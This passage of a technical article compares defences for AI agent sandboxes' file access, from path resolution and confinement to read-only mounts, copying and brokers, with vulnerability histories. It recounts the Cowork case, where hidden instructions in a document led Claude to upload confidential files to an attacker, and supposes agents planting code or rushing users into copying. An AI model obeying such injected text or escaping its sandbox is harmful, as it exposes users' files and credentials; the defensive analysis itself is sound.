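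Each openat2 option applies only to the call that uses it, so a server has to use it every time. Because openat2 only opens and creates files, a server that deletes or renames a file has to open the parent directory safely and then act on a name within it.

### Holding on to the file

A server can avoid many of these problems by not looking up a file's path again after opening it. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a handle, a reference that stays attached to that file even if someone renames or deletes the file or puts a link in its place. Docker's server would have been safe if it had kept a handle to the deleted file instead of reopening it from a stored path.

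Samba's developers eventually moved to handles. Allison (2022), in *Great article on Samba symlink fixes at Linux Weekly News !*, explained that Samba still uses the path for a quick test of whether a file exists. Allison did not consider this a security problem because, although someone could interfere with the test, Samba collects the information it returns to the user through a handle.

If virtiofsd keeps a handle for every file the guest has looked up, it needs a great many, and a guest could once use up the host's whole supply of open files that way. By default, virtiofsd now tries to store a compact identifier for each file instead. To reopen files from these identifiers, it needs a special right that lets it read files regardless of their permissions. According to docs.rs' *virtiofsd 1.14.0*, the documentation of the current version, virtiofsd can't use the identifiers without that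 right and so has to keep many files open. Reducing the server's rights therefore brings back some of the pressure on the host's supply of open files.

Even virtiofsd sometimes relies on file paths. When an administrator moves a running virtual machine to another computer, one method has virtiofsd look up the paths of the files in use and reopen them at the destination. If another program renames or deletes files in the meantime, the move can lose or corrupt data. An optional check confirms that the destination opened the same files, but it works only if both computers use the same shared directory.

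### Confining the server

In September 2022 Colin Walters asked virtiofsd's developers to add a mode based on openat2. He was building operating system images in containers that lacked the special privileges virtiofsd's existing protection needed, so his project was still using 9p despite its bugs. German Maglione, who worked on virtiofsd, objected to calling openat2 a sandbox, because an attacker who took over virtiofsd could open files without the restriction.

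Hajnoczi called openat2 a voluntary mechanism, since the program has to keep calling it. A mount namespace is mandatory because the kernel applies it to every request the program makes. It gives the program its own view of the file system, with the shared folder as the top directory. Hajnoczi still supported adding openat2 unless the developers could find something stronger that also worked without privileges.

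Walters doubted that the existing namespace code would contain a compromised virtiofsd, and thought paths leading out of the shared folder were the main worry anyway. Walters's proposal would have been a real improvement over no confinement for path errors, but it would have done nothing against an attacker who controlled the server through a memory error.

Virtiofsd 1.14.0 has three isolation modes. The default uses namespaces. The second, `chroot`, makes the shared folder the program's top directory without creating namespaces. Hajnoczi described this mode as weaker when introducing it for containers, partly because it leaves the host's other mounted file systems in place. The documentation recommends against the third mode, `none`, which provides no isolation, and lists no mode based on openat2.

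Confinement works best on a server that also has few rights. By default, virtiofsd keeps the right to override file permissions and create device files. When an ordinary user runs it, it can't create device files, but without a sandbox it can still open that user's private files, so the server needs both a sandbox and limited rights. Linux can provide both through a user namespace, which gives a program some of root's powers, but only inside its own limited environment.

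Confinement does not help if the export root is too broad, as Cowork's was. The host must also enforce any limit on writing. *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes how Docker applied a read-only setting inside the guest but not to the underlying share, so unprivileged code in the guest could write to the folder.

### What Rust changes

Rust is a programming language designed to prevent most memory errors. QEMU's developers deprecated the original virtiofsd, written in C, in favour of a Rust version, and later removed the C version. Gilbert explained that the Rust version had received more development and "has held up well".

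Edera's *We Rewrote the Last C Component in Our Stack. It Got Faster* gives the best case for a rewrite. Edera, which sells isolated containers, replaced QEMU's 9p server with its own in Rust. The guest and the server exchange requests through shared memory, and the guest records how much data it has put there. If that number is false, a server written in C can treat a small buffer as if it held an enormous amount of data and overflow it. Rust checks a buffer's bounds when the program uses it, so a similar mistake would normally stop the program instead of corrupting memory.

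The company expected the rewrite to be slower, but reading and writing large files became 13 to 23% faster. It credits most of the speedup to a better design that would also have been possible in C. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it weakens the argument that safer file servers must be slow.

Edera also lists a QEMU flaw that let a guest exhaust the host's memory. Rust helps less with this kind of flaw, because a Rust program can still reserve too much memory or fail to release it. A Rust program could also have lacked the limits that QEMU's maintainers added in 2026.

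Writing a program in Rust also doesn't ensure that it keeps paths inside the intended folder. Firecracker, a microVM monitor written in Rust, includes a program called the jailer that helps to confine it. OSV's *CVE-2026-1386* describes a flaw in which the jailer, when run as root, could follow a link and overwrite files elsewhere on the host. This was the same kind of path error, although it did not provide a way out of a guest because the attacker had to be a host user who could write to the jailer's directories.

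### Which defence stops which flaw

The table is for a server that applies each defence to every operation. The shared folder is writable in every row except the one about read-only sharing. "Confined" means that the server can access only the shared folder and has no more rights than an ordinary user.

| Flaw | Resolution that can't leave | Handles, not stored paths | Confined server | Only the chosen folder shared | Access modes enforced on the host | Memory-safe language |
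|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text check misses `..` (VMware) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Server follows a link (QEMU's 9p) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Path changes during a request (VirtualBox) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Server reopens a stored path (Docker) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Server opens a device file (virtiofsd, 9p) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
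| Memory error (VMware, VirtualBox) | No | No | Partly | No | No | Mostly |
| Read-only applied only in the guest (Kata, Docker) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Share too wide (Cowork) | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| No limit on memory or open files (QEMU) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hard link to an outside file | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Unsafe settings (Kata) | No | No | No | No | No | No |

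Handles only partly protect against a path that changes during a request, because the server still has to follow a path safely to get its first handle. Confining the server doesn't prevent memory errors, but it limits what an attacker can do after taking it over.

Confinement covers the most rows, and it protects against path errors that nobody has found yet. A developer with time for only one improvement should probably choose it, after checking that the export root is right.

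### What gets past all of them

Hard links, which Docker documents as an exception to its folder limit, get past every defence in the table. If Ana's price list in `site` is hard-linked to a file in her accounts, a request for it never leaves `site`, so openat2 permits it. A handle refers to the same file whichever name the server used, and a confined server can reach the file because one of its names is inside the folder.

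A confined guest can't create a hard link to a file it has no access to, so someone on the host must have made the link, perhaps without realising. Some package managers, such as pnpm, can save disk space by hard-linking one stored copy of a code library into many projects. An agent that edits the library in one project could then change it in the others. The file server could refuse files with more than one name, but it can't easily tell whether the other names are inside or outside the folder. Keeping the project on its own volume is more reliable, since hard links can't cross volumes.

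Settings can undo any of the defences, as Kata's did. Operators may also have practical reasons to choose a weaker mode, as Walters's containers show. Vivek Goyal, another participant in the 2022 discussion, first suggested making openat2 the default, but then preferred to make it optional because he had had to reverse so many earlier changes to defaults. The Linux manual contains a similar warning that careless use of the option that forbids all links can break working systems, because links are widely used.

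A safe file server also does not protect other host programs that use the guest's files, such as Kata's runtime in 2020. In November 2026, Docker changed how its sandboxes write diagnostic reports so that a link already in the workspace could no longer cause a report to overwrite another file on the host.

### How much of each explanation survives

Bugs are a good explanation for failures in the file server itself. Known methods would have stopped nearly all the path errors, and memory-safe languages prevent most of the memory errors. The Kata flaw that Bombo announced provides something close to a controlled comparison, because virtiofsd's default confinement would have kept the same request inside the shared folder.

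The design explanation is right that escapes happen because a privileged program acts on paths that the guest controls. The strongest defences remove part of that combination. Confinement takes away the server's access to other files, and file handles reduce its dependence on paths. So the explanation doesn't imply that escapes must continue after those changes. None of the escapes described so far broke out of the Rust virtiofsd's default confinement. This is modest evidence, because flaws can go unnoticed for years, as they did in QEMU's 9p server.

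Users of desktop agents may not benefit from any of this yet. The agent escapes of July and September 2026 both affected Macs, which have neither openat2 nor Linux namespaces. macOS can confine programs with Seatbelt, which Anthropic uses to restrict Claude Code. Docker's flaw exposed files throughout the user's account, so its file server was not confined to the workspace. Before relying on a sandbox, a customer should ask the vendor which host files an attacker with full control of the file server could open.

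## Read-only mounts

With a read-only mount, an agent can open the files in a shared folder but cannot change, delete or add files. Ana might choose one if she wanted an agent to find and report broken links on her website. A careless or misled agent could give her a bad report but could not damage her pages.

Read-only mounts suit reference material and tasks that end in an answer instead of an edited file. Anthropic's guide for administrators gives the example of employees who work in their own folder and consult a shared one that Claude cannot alter. In its account of containment, Anthropic applies the same reasoning to databases, writing that developers can deploy an agent far more broadly if it can only read the data than if it can write to a live system.

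A read-only folder also prevents a compromised agent from leaving anything behind in it. Some files in a programming project run on the host when the user builds the project or commits to Git, so an agent that can write to them can plant code there. Anthropic is also concerned about hidden instructions in a mounted workspace, because the agent rereads them each time it starts. In clone mode, Docker mounts the user's repository read-only, partly to keep an agent from planting files in it.

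A read-only share also blocks path errors that depend on rearranging the folder, as VirtualBox's and Docker's did. It does not fix a faulty file server, and VMware's 2007 flaw still let a guest read files all over the host.

### Enforcement in the guest and on the host

When a guest mounts a shared folder, the guest's kernel can mark the mount as read-only. If a program then tries to write to the folder, the kernel rejects the request before it reaches the host. This stops an ordinary program from deleting files by accident. However, root in the guest controls the kernel and can remove the mark, or bypass the read-only check by sending requests directly to the file server.

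The host can refuse writes instead, either in the file server or by making the directory read-only for the file server. Root in the guest cannot override either restriction, as long as the host applies it to every operation. In 2026, QEMU's 9p server failed to apply the restriction to one operation, so some guests could still empty files in a read-only share.

In February 2020 a developer asked on the virtio-fs mailing list what would happen if some of a container's folders were read-only. Hajnoczi replied in *One virtiofs daemon per exported dir requirement* (2020) that Kata Containers could apply the restriction at two levels. A program in the guest could make the folder read-only for the container, and the directory should also be read-only on the host, so a write that reached the host should fail. Hajnoczi had not confirmed that Kata did this and asked whether anyone wanted to check.

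Nine months later, NVD's *CVE-2020-28914 Detail* (2020) recorded that Kata had applied only the first restriction.

In May 2020, virtiofsd had no read-only mode of its own, so Tomko (2020), in *qemu*, made the management tool libvirt reject any virtio-fs share that an administrator had marked read-only. This was inconvenient but safe, because the administrator got an error message instead of a read-only setting that had no effect.

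The check did not cover cases where administrators started virtiofsd themselves and had libvirt connect to it. Red Hat's *Should fail to define guest with externally launched virtiofsd* reports that libvirt accepted the read-only setting in that case, and that a file written in the guest still appeared on the host. Libvirt 9.9.0 fixed this.

Virtiofsd 1.13.0 added a read-only mode, according to the change log of openSUSE (2025), a Linux distribution that packaged it in January 2025. The release notes for libvirt 11.0.0, from the same month, announce support for read-only shares. Red Hat then found that the old gap had reopened. Libvirt 11.2.0 accepted the read-only setting for a separately started virtiofsd, but the setting had no effect. Libvirt's developers fixed this again in 11.9.0. Presumably they had removed the general refusal once virtiofsd supported read-only mode, without allowing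 for servers that libvirt does not start and so cannot configure.

Virtiofsd's read-only mode blocks writes from the guest, but it is not equivalent to a read-only mount. Reading a file can still update its last-access time, according to docs.rs. This hardly matters to most users, though an investigator who relied on those times after an incident would need to know.

The guest's description of a folder is poor evidence of what the host enforces. In 2021 a virtio-fs developer noticed that a directory that was read-only on the host appeared writable in the guest. Reitz (2021), in *Query about announce_submounts and ro/rw mounts*, explained that nobody had thought of sending the read-only status to the guest. The mistake was harmless because the host would still have refused the write. It is much worse when the guest shows a folder as read-only but the host accepts writes, as happened in two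 sandboxes for agents in 2026.

### BoxLite and Docker Sandboxes

BoxLite is a sandbox that runs untrusted code in containers inside lightweight virtual machines. Its developers promised that users could share a host folder read-only, but the function they used from libkrun, its virtual machine library, could only share folders as writable. BoxLite therefore had the guest mount the folder read-only.

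GitHub's *BoxLite* advisory, published on 21 May 2026, explains why this failed. Linux divides root's power into separate rights called capabilities, and BoxLite gave every container all 41 of them. One of these let code in the container restore write access to the folder. BoxLite's log listed the folder as read-only, although BoxLite had never passed that setting to libkrun.

The flaw, CVE-2026-46695, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. According to the advisory, people who run agents in BoxLite often share their code, credentials and configuration files read-only. If malicious code in the sandbox could alter those files, it might be able to run code on the host. RustSec's *Read-only volume remount bypass via guest CAP_SYS_ADMIN* (2026) calls the flaw a sandbox escape because read-only access was part of what BoxLite promised its users.

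BoxLite 0.9.0, released on 29 April, made two changes that bear on the flaw:

- It uses a newer version of libkrun that enforces read-only access on the host's side of the virtio-fs device.
- It gives containers 14 capabilities instead of 41, leaving out the one that the attack needed.

The first change matters more because it still works if malicious code regains the missing capability. The second makes the attack harder but still relies on the guest to enforce the restriction. There was no workaround for older versions, so users had to update. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46695* (2026) dates the CVE entry to 10 June, six weeks after the fix.

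Docker's flaw, CVE-2026-18171, became public on 12 August 2026. It affected folders that an operator attached to a sandbox at run time. Docker Sandboxes made such a folder read-only where the agent's container mounted it, but recorded no access mode for the underlying virtio-fs share. The guest could therefore still write to the folder through that share. Unlike BoxLite's flaw, this one required no special rights in the guest.

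Docker's CVE record lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected on macOS, Linux and Windows, and credits Robbe Van Roey of Aikido Security with the discovery. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the entry appeared.

| Product | Year | What malicious code needed | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kata Containers | 2020 | A way out of its container into the guest | 7.1 |
| BoxLite | 2026 | The rights every container had by default | 10.0 |
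| Docker Sandboxes | 2026 | No special rights | 5.7 |

Docker's flaw required the least of an attacker but has the lowest score. The scores use different versions of the CVSS scale, but BoxLite's also includes what an attacker could do after changing the files, including running code on the host and stealing credentials, while Docker's includes only the changes themselves. Either approach could be right for a particular user, depending on what the folder holds. An attacker could do little with old invoices except falsify them, but could do much more with scripts that the user runs every morning.

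A read-only restriction can also cover fewer files than the user expects. Kubernetes' *KEP-3857* warns that if a USB drive is mounted inside a read-only folder, the drive may remain writable, because the ordinary read-only setting does not extend to other file systems mounted below that folder. The proposal adds a way to make everything below the folder read-only as well.

### Secrets in readable folders

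Even a perfectly enforced read-only mount does not keep the files secret. Suppose Ana's website takes payments, and the key for the payment service is in a file named `.env` in her project folder. Developers often keep passwords and keys in such a file and tell Git to ignore it, so they don't publish it with the rest of the project.

A file share includes files that Git ignores, so an agent with read-only access to a repository can still read `.env`. Docker warns that its read-only repository mount, which includes untracked and ignored files, protects the project "from modification, not from inspection". It recommends keeping secrets outside the working folder or having its host-side proxy add them to outgoing requests.

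Docker's page is less clear about Git's own settings. It says that credentials in the repository's configuration file stay on the host, which is true in the sense that the agent's private copy has a separate configuration. But it also says that the agent can read every file under the repository's top-level directory, which includes the original configuration file. A user who has saved a password there should assume that the agent can read it. The Git history can also be a problem, because it may still contain a key that Ana deleted last year.

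A secret can leave the computer even without an attacker, because the agent passes what it reads to the language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. Ana may be willing to let that company have her web pages but not her payment key.

The more a shared folder contains, the harder it is to know what is in it. Marking the home folder read-only would not stop an agent from reading the SSH keys there, which is one reason Anthropic advises against listing the folder at all.

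Marking a shared folder read-only might not protect its files from changes. The desktop app that runs Cowork also offers Code sessions for programming. According to Anthropic, a read-only entry for the home folder keeps Claude from changing it in Cowork but not in a Code session. On Windows, the list of permitted folders does not confine shell commands in a Code session. Where a sandbox does confine them, they can still read files outside the listed folders unless the administrator turns on a further setting. Testing the restriction only in Cowork would therefore mislead an administrator about what it does in Code sessions.

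### The Cowork upload case

In May 2026, Anthropic described an attack that stole files from a Cowork workspace. The attack had become public in January, soon after Cowork's launch, when the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated it. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), it began when a user connected a folder of confidential files and asked Claude to analyse a document that contained hidden instructions to upload a file to the attacker's Anthropic account.

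Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork defended against this kind of theft by allowing connections only to approved domains, to keep a misled agent from sending data to strangers. Anthropic's own service was on the approved list, and Cowork could not work without it. That service also accepts file uploads from anyone with an account, so the attacker only had to supply a key.

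A read-only mount would have made no difference, because Claude did not need to change anything in the folder. The user was also unlikely to notice in time. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that the upload required no further approval. PromptArmor said it published the demonstration partly to help users recognise the "suspicious actions" that Anthropic had told them to watch for. Spotting such actions is a lot to expect of people who use Cowork so that they don't have to follow every step.

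By 16 January, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was preparing an update to the virtual machine. Its fix was a proxy that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects any request Claude makes with an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

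The proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says this is because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, whereas the source of a request can be identified inside the virtual machine. This is reasonable, but an agent that becomes root in the guest could presumably interfere with the proxy, much as code in BoxLite's containers could undo a read-only setting. The fix therefore protects well against a misled agent with ordinary rights, but less well against one that has taken over the guest.

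Anthropic now thinks of each entry on a list of approved domains as permission to use everything the domain offers, including functions nobody considered when approving it. For example, a code-hosting site that an agent needs for downloading libraries may also let it publish files.

Network filters can fail too. Lutra Security's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) describes a gap, disclosed in June, that let code in a sandbox send data to destinations the user had not approved. Ana would do better to move her payment key out of the website folder before sharing the folder, even read-only, than to rely on a network filter to stop the key from being sent out.

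## Copying files in and out

Ana could also copy her website, without the payment key, into the virtual machine and copy the agent's changes back when it finishes. In this arrangement, called copy-in/copy-out, the agent never works on her real files, so if it deletes everything it has, she loses only the copy.

A mounted folder lets the guest send requests to the host's file server for as long as the mount lasts, which a guest with only a copy can't do. With copies, files move between guest and host only when Ana starts a transfer, and she can look through the results before they replace anything. The guest also can't rearrange a folder that the host is using, as guests did in the VirtualBox and Docker escapes.

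However, a program on the host still has to receive the results, and copying is only as safe as that program because the guest controls the files' names, links and contents.

### How Qubes OS copies files

Qubes OS is an operating system that divides a user's work among virtual machines called qubes, so that an infected attachment in one qube can't reach the documents in another. A privileged system called dom0 manages the qubes and is the nearest equivalent of a host. Qubes users have copied files between qubes since at least May 2011, when Wojtczuk announced a fix for a bug that could cut copied files short (*An update for qubes-core-appvm package is available, fixes a reliability-related bug*, 2011).

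To copy a file, the user right-clicks it, chooses the copy command, and selects the receiving qube in a dialog displayed by dom0. According to an older version of the Qubes OS manual, *copying files*, dom0 displays the dialog so that no qube can fake the user's consent. The file arrives in a folder named after the qube that sent it.

Qubes OS's *Inter-qube file copying (qfilecopy)* explains the design of the system's copying tool. In early versions, dom0 attached a virtual disk to the sending qube and then to the receiving one, like a USB stick moved between two computers. This was slow, and the receiving qube's kernel had to interpret a partition table and file system that the sender controlled. The current tool sends a stream of data instead.

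The designers also avoided tar and cpio, two standard archive programs, because they did not want to inherit those programs' vulnerabilities. Their own receiving program handles only files, directories and symbolic links, along with a few details such as permissions. About 100 lines of its code interpret the sender's data. The program runs with the incoming folder as its top directory, so it can't alter files elsewhere.

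The current manual, Qubes OS's *How to copy and move files*, describes copying files between qubes as safer than copying them between two physically separate computers. That is plausible for the transfer itself, since a computer that reads a USB stick has to interpret the stick's file system. But a copied image may still exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. The manual therefore advises users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones.

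People who use agents can't follow that advice, because they want the agent's results on the host. Qubes itself departs from it when a user opens a file in a disposable virtual machine. Qubes copies the file in, lets the user edit it there, and copies it back if it has changed, even though the file may have compromised the machine by then.

### Flaws in the Qubes tools

Qubes OS published 116 security bulletins between 2011 and July 2026. Most concern processors or Xen, the hypervisor Qubes uses, and only one mentions file copying in its title. That bulletin, from January 2015, announced a race condition, presumably the one Marczykowski-Górecki (2015) had fixed in *filecopy* nine days earlier.

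If the user moved a folder while files were still arriving in it, a malicious sender could place a file anywhere in the receiving qube. The receiving program's confinement to the incoming folder worked only if folders stayed in place, and the same was true of VirtualBox's path check until 2017. The fix made the incoming folder a separate mount, so that moving a directory out of it became a copy followed by a deletion and the receiving program had no access to the new location.

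Other bulletins concern the software around the copy:

- In 2014, Rutkowska (2014), in *Qubes Security Bulletin #9*, reported that sending a file to another qube for opening could also send up to 255 bytes of the sending program's environment, the settings it receives when it starts. Rutkowska knew of no practical use for the leak. The code had worked correctly until its developer, whom Rutkowska called one of the world's best bug hunters, reorganised it some months later.
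- Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 089* (2023) announced a memory error in qrexec, the system that carries requests and files between qubes.
- Qubes OS's *QSB-104* (2024) describes a keyboard bug. If the user chose the copy command with the Enter key, the source qube could act as if the key were still held down, and open the file. Someone who wanted to move a suspicious attachment to a safer qube before opening it might have opened it in the email qube.

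The most serious flaw, which became public in August 2026, affected every release of Qubes OS. After dom0 copies files to a qube, the qube sends back a confirmation with the name of the last file it received. If the confirmation reports an error, dom0 displays a message containing that name. According to Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (2026), dom0 did not clean the name properly before using it in the command that displayed the message. A malicious qube could therefore run its own command in dom0 and take control of the whole system. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-82636* (2026) lists the severity as 7.9.

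This attack worked when the user copied files from the most trusted system to a less trusted one, the direction the manual recommends. The manual's advice addressed the contents of the files, but the less trusted system also sends back a reply. The 100 lines of careful code in the receiving program did not help, because the flaw was in the sender's error message. Anyone assessing a copy tool should count every line of code that handles data from the guest, including those that run only when a transfer fails.

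### Docker's clone mode, step by step

Docker offers copying for projects kept in Git. Docker introduced clone mode in version 0.31.0 of its sandboxes, replacing an option that had given the agent a separate working directory on the host. Based on Docker's *Use Git with sandboxes*, Ana would use it like this:

1. She starts a new sandbox for her website project in clone mode. She can't switch an existing sandbox to this mode.
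2. Docker mounts her repository in the guest, read-only.
3. Docker makes a private clone of the repository in the guest's own storage, with its own files and branches.
4. The agent edits the clone and commits its changes, preferably on a new branch.
5. Ana fetches those commits. Docker has already added the clone to her repository as a remote, Git's term for another copy of a project with which it can exchange commits. The commits arrive through a socket that only her account on the host can use.
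6. She compares the agent's branch with her own. Her working files change only if she merges the branch or switches to it.

Some Git programs can't use the socket, so Docker has a compatibility setting that serves the clone on a local network port instead. The port has no password, so other accounts on the same computer can read the project and its history.

Clone mode is only partly a form of copying, because it still uses a mount. The agent's changes leave the guest as commits, but the original files reach the guest through a file server. The agent can send requests to that server throughout the session and use it to read secrets in the repository. Ana's files are safe from changes only if the host enforces the read-only setting, which Docker had failed to do for folders attached at run time.

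The agent can also bypass the review on the host by pushing its work online. The clone inherits the addresses of the project's online remotes, and by default programs in the guest can use the host's SSH agent to log in to them. Docker suggests asking the agent to push its branch as an alternative to fetching it. That may be fine if a colleague has to approve the branch online, but if Ana's hosting company publishes every new commit, visitors could see the agent's work before she does.

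### `docker cp` and `kubectl cp`

The `docker cp` command copies files between an ordinary Docker container and the host. CVE-2018-15664 was a race condition in this command. Docker checked where a path led and then used the path while the container was still running, so a malicious container could replace it with a symbolic link between the two steps. The container could then read or write host files with root privileges.

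In CVE-2019-14271, a helper program on the host was confined to the container's file system while it copied files. Such confinement is usually a good defence, but here it meant the helper could load code libraries from the container, so a malicious container could supply code for the host to run.

Kubernetes has a similar command, `kubectl cp`. To copy files out, it runs tar in the container to pack them into an archive, then unpacks the archive on the user's computer. A malicious container can put anything in that archive. In 2018 Kubernetes fixed CVE-2018-1002100, which let a container overwrite files on the user's computer, and in 2019 it fixed four more flaws in the same command, starting with CVE-2019-1002101. Some of the later flaws existed because an earlier fix was incomplete, as with VMware's path check in 2008.

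### Archives and links in 2026

Docker's products unpack archives with a library named go-archive. MITRE's *CVE-2026-17106* (2026) explains that the library checked the text of each file's path to decide where the file would land, then let the operating system follow the path. A path that looked safe could therefore lead out of the destination folder through a link that the archive had created. The record gives the flaw a score of 7.1.

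Ron Masas, a researcher at the security company Imperva, was among those who reported the flaw. According to Imperva's *CopyEscape*, when a user copied a file out of a malicious container with `docker cp`, the container could create or replace any file that the user could write, which might lead to its code running on the host. Docker later confirmed that the flaw also affected copying files out with `sbx cp`, the equivalent command for its agent sandboxes.

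Qubes's designers had refused to use standard archive programs because of this kind of risk. Their own tool had flaws too, but the incoming folder was the receiving program's root directory, so a link in the transferred files could not lead outside that folder. go-archive did not confine its file operations to the destination folder.

Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.38.0 of its sandboxes and version 4.86.0 of Docker Desktop, its main application for personal computers. It released the Desktop fix on 10 August, eight days before the CVE record appeared. Docker's notice for Desktop users mentions only the container command, so anyone relying on it would not have learned that agent sandboxes were affected. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality*, an alert from Britain's health service, mentions both commands.

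The CVE record's only advice for people who could not update is to avoid extracting untrusted archives. This is of little use with an agent, because its output may not be trustworthy.

A second flaw in `sbx cp`, CVE-2026-103916, became public on 3 November with a score of 8.4. According to stack.watch, the command did not safely confine host paths to a shared workspace. If Ana shared her website folder and used `sbx cp` with it, a malicious sandbox could replace something in the folder with a link. Her next copy might then follow the link on the host. Copying into the sandbox could give it a private file from elsewhere on her laptop, and copying out could overwrite such a file with data from the sandbox.

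The guest prepared this attack through a writable shared folder, so it presumably could not have carried it out with only a copy of the files. The flaw is therefore a reason to avoid combining copying with a writable shared folder. stack.watch's entry does not name a fixed version, so users should avoid running `sbx cp` on a folder that the sandbox can write to until they have confirmed with Docker that their version has a fix.

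| Flaw | Copy tool | What the tool trusted | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-15664 | `docker cp` | A path in a running container | Access to host files as root |
| CVE-2019-14271 | `docker cp` | A code library from the container | Container's code runs on the host |
| CVE-2018-1002100 | `kubectl cp` | An archive from the container | Files overwritten on the user's computer |
| CVE-2026-17106 | `docker cp`, `sbx cp` | Links in an archive | Files overwritten outside the destination |
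| CVE-2026-103916 | `sbx cp` | Links in a shared workspace | Host files read or overwritten |
| CVE-2026-82636 | Qubes's copy from dom0 | A file name in a reply | Control of the whole system |

In each case, a program running with the user's or root's rights trusted a name, link or file from the guest. This is the same confused-deputy problem as in the shared-folder flaws, and the defences for file servers would help here too.

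### Fewer chances for the guest

A live mount gives a malicious guest far more opportunities to attack the host than copying. When an agent builds Ana's website in a mounted folder, it may open thousands of files in an afternoon, and each one takes several requests. The guest controls when to send them and can retry a race until it wins. With copying, the host may process the guest's files only once, at the end of the task, so a guest that relies on a race has to win it during that transfer.

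Copying also requires simpler software on the host, so developers have less to get right. A copy tool only has to read or create files, while a file server also has to support renaming, deletion and files that are still open after deletion, which was where Docker's virtio-fs server failed.

Severity scores reflect part of this difference. Docker's virtio-fs flaw scored 9.4 and needed no action from the user, whereas the archive flaw scored 7.1, partly because the user had to start a copy. But this requirement protects people less than it seems to, because tasks normally end with the user copying the results out, so an attacker who controls the agent only has to wait. The agent could also hurry Ana into copying by telling her that an urgent repair is ready.

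A single transfer can also contain a lot of hostile input. An archive may hold thousands of paths and links, prepared without time pressure, and the go-archive flaw did not depend on timing. If a developer has a script copy the results out after every task, the user no longer chooses when to copy, and copying loses much of its advantage over a mount.

Stopping the virtual machine before copying would prevent races, because nothing in it could change during the transfer. But the host would then have to read the guest's virtual disk and interpret a file system that the guest had written, the risk that led Qubes's designers to abandon virtual disks. Docker's clone mode avoids this by having the guest send its commits while it is running. Git on the host still has to interpret those commits. In November 2026, Docker disclosed a flaw in which a repository's own Git settings could cause a program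 to run on the host during a fetch, although a sandbox in clone mode could not plant those settings.

### What copying costs

The most obvious drawback of copying is having to merge changes, and outrig gives this as a reason to avoid copies. Git can often combine edits to different lines automatically, but outside Git there may be no good way to merge. If an agent reorganises a copy of a downloads folder while new downloads arrive in the original, the user has to compare the two folders or repeat the work.

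A copy can also be out of date from the start. A Git clone contains only committed work, so an agent in clone mode may begin without the edits that Ana made this morning but has not committed. The clone also lacks files that Git ignores, such as installed code libraries, which the agent may have to reinstall.

Each clone takes up disk space on top of the original. Docker keeps the clone, along with everything the agent has installed, until the user removes the sandbox. Removing it deletes any commits that the user has not fetched and the agent has not pushed. Fetching works only while the sandbox is running, so a user who has stopped it has to restart it to fetch the work.

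A strict copy tool can be annoying to use. Qubes OS 4.2.0 began to reject files whose names contained non-Latin characters or certain symbols, because some programs handle unusual names unsafely. This would have made copying nearly useless for someone who names files in Russian or Japanese. According to Qubes OS's *Copying and moving files between qubes is less restrictive*, users reported worse problems than the developers had expected, and version 4.2.2 relaxed the rule.

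Even some Qubes users, who chose an unusually inconvenient operating system for its security, want shared folders. In the forum thread *Best Way To Setup A Global Share Folder?*, one user acknowledged the likely security risks but still offered to pay someone to develop a way to share files between qubes.

The inspection that copying allows also takes time. Reviewing one set of results is easier than approving hundreds of separate commands, but the set may be very large. The developer who had Claude Code move a blog to new software had stopped reading individual changes, and would probably have checked a few pages of a copy and accepted the rest. Copying would still have protected the original blog until the developer accepted the changes.

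## Access through a broker

A copied folder gives the agent every file at once, including files the task doesn't need. With a broker, the sandbox starts with no host files. To get one, the agent sends a request to the broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox, which decides whether to allow the request and, if so, carries it out.

Suppose Ana asks an agent to correct the opening hours on her website. The agent asks the broker for a list of pages, reads the contact page and sends back a new version. The broker could refuse any request for `.env`, ask Ana before deleting anything, and keep a log that the agent can't alter. In principle a file server could do some of this too, but it receives a stream of small requests from the guest's kernel. Ana can understand a request to replace the contact page, whereas nobody could sensibly approve thousands of kernel requests in an afternoon.

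Like a broker, a file server is a trusted program that opens files for an untrusted guest. A broker is an improvement only if it handles requests more safely or refuses some that a file server would allow.

### gVisor's gofer

gVisor handles a container's system calls in a kernel of its own, called the Sentry. Google runs some of its internal services in gVisor, and some of those need files stored on other computers. The Sentry shares its execution context with the untrusted program, so gVisor's developers assume that an attacker may take it over. They therefore didn't want it to hold the credentials for those remote files. As gVisor (2023) explains, they gave the job to a separate program outside the sandbox, the gofer, and used the same program for local files to keep the design simple.

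In the original arrangement, the Sentry sends the gofer a request to open or create a file. The gofer checks the request and carries it out, according to Google Cloud. It can then pass the Sentry a handle to the open file, which the Sentry uses to read and write directly, according to gVisor's *Security Model*. In a stricter arrangement, the gofer performs every operation itself. Each container has its own gofer with access only to what that container needs, so taking over one gofer should not expose another container's files.

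In 2023 gVisor stopped asking the gofer, a separate process, for each file by default, because each request takes time. The gofer now gives the Sentry a handle to the top directory of each mount, and the Sentry opens the files below it. Linux prevents the Sentry from going above that directory or following a link out of it. Looking up a file's details became more than twice as fast. In tests closer to real use, the workloads took 12% less time and loading the Ruby programming language took 17% less.

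In exchange, gVisor had to let the Sentry open files and give it the gofer's rights, including the right to override file permissions. The developers acknowledge that gVisor now depends less on filtering system calls and more on Linux's isolation of file systems. They called the old model "overly restrictive" for files on the same computer. Users can switch direct access off.

Removing the broker makes sense if the container is allowed to use everything in the folder, because a broker that would approve every request only adds delay. It would make less sense for Ana, who wants the agent to have access to her web pages but not her payment key.

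### File pickers

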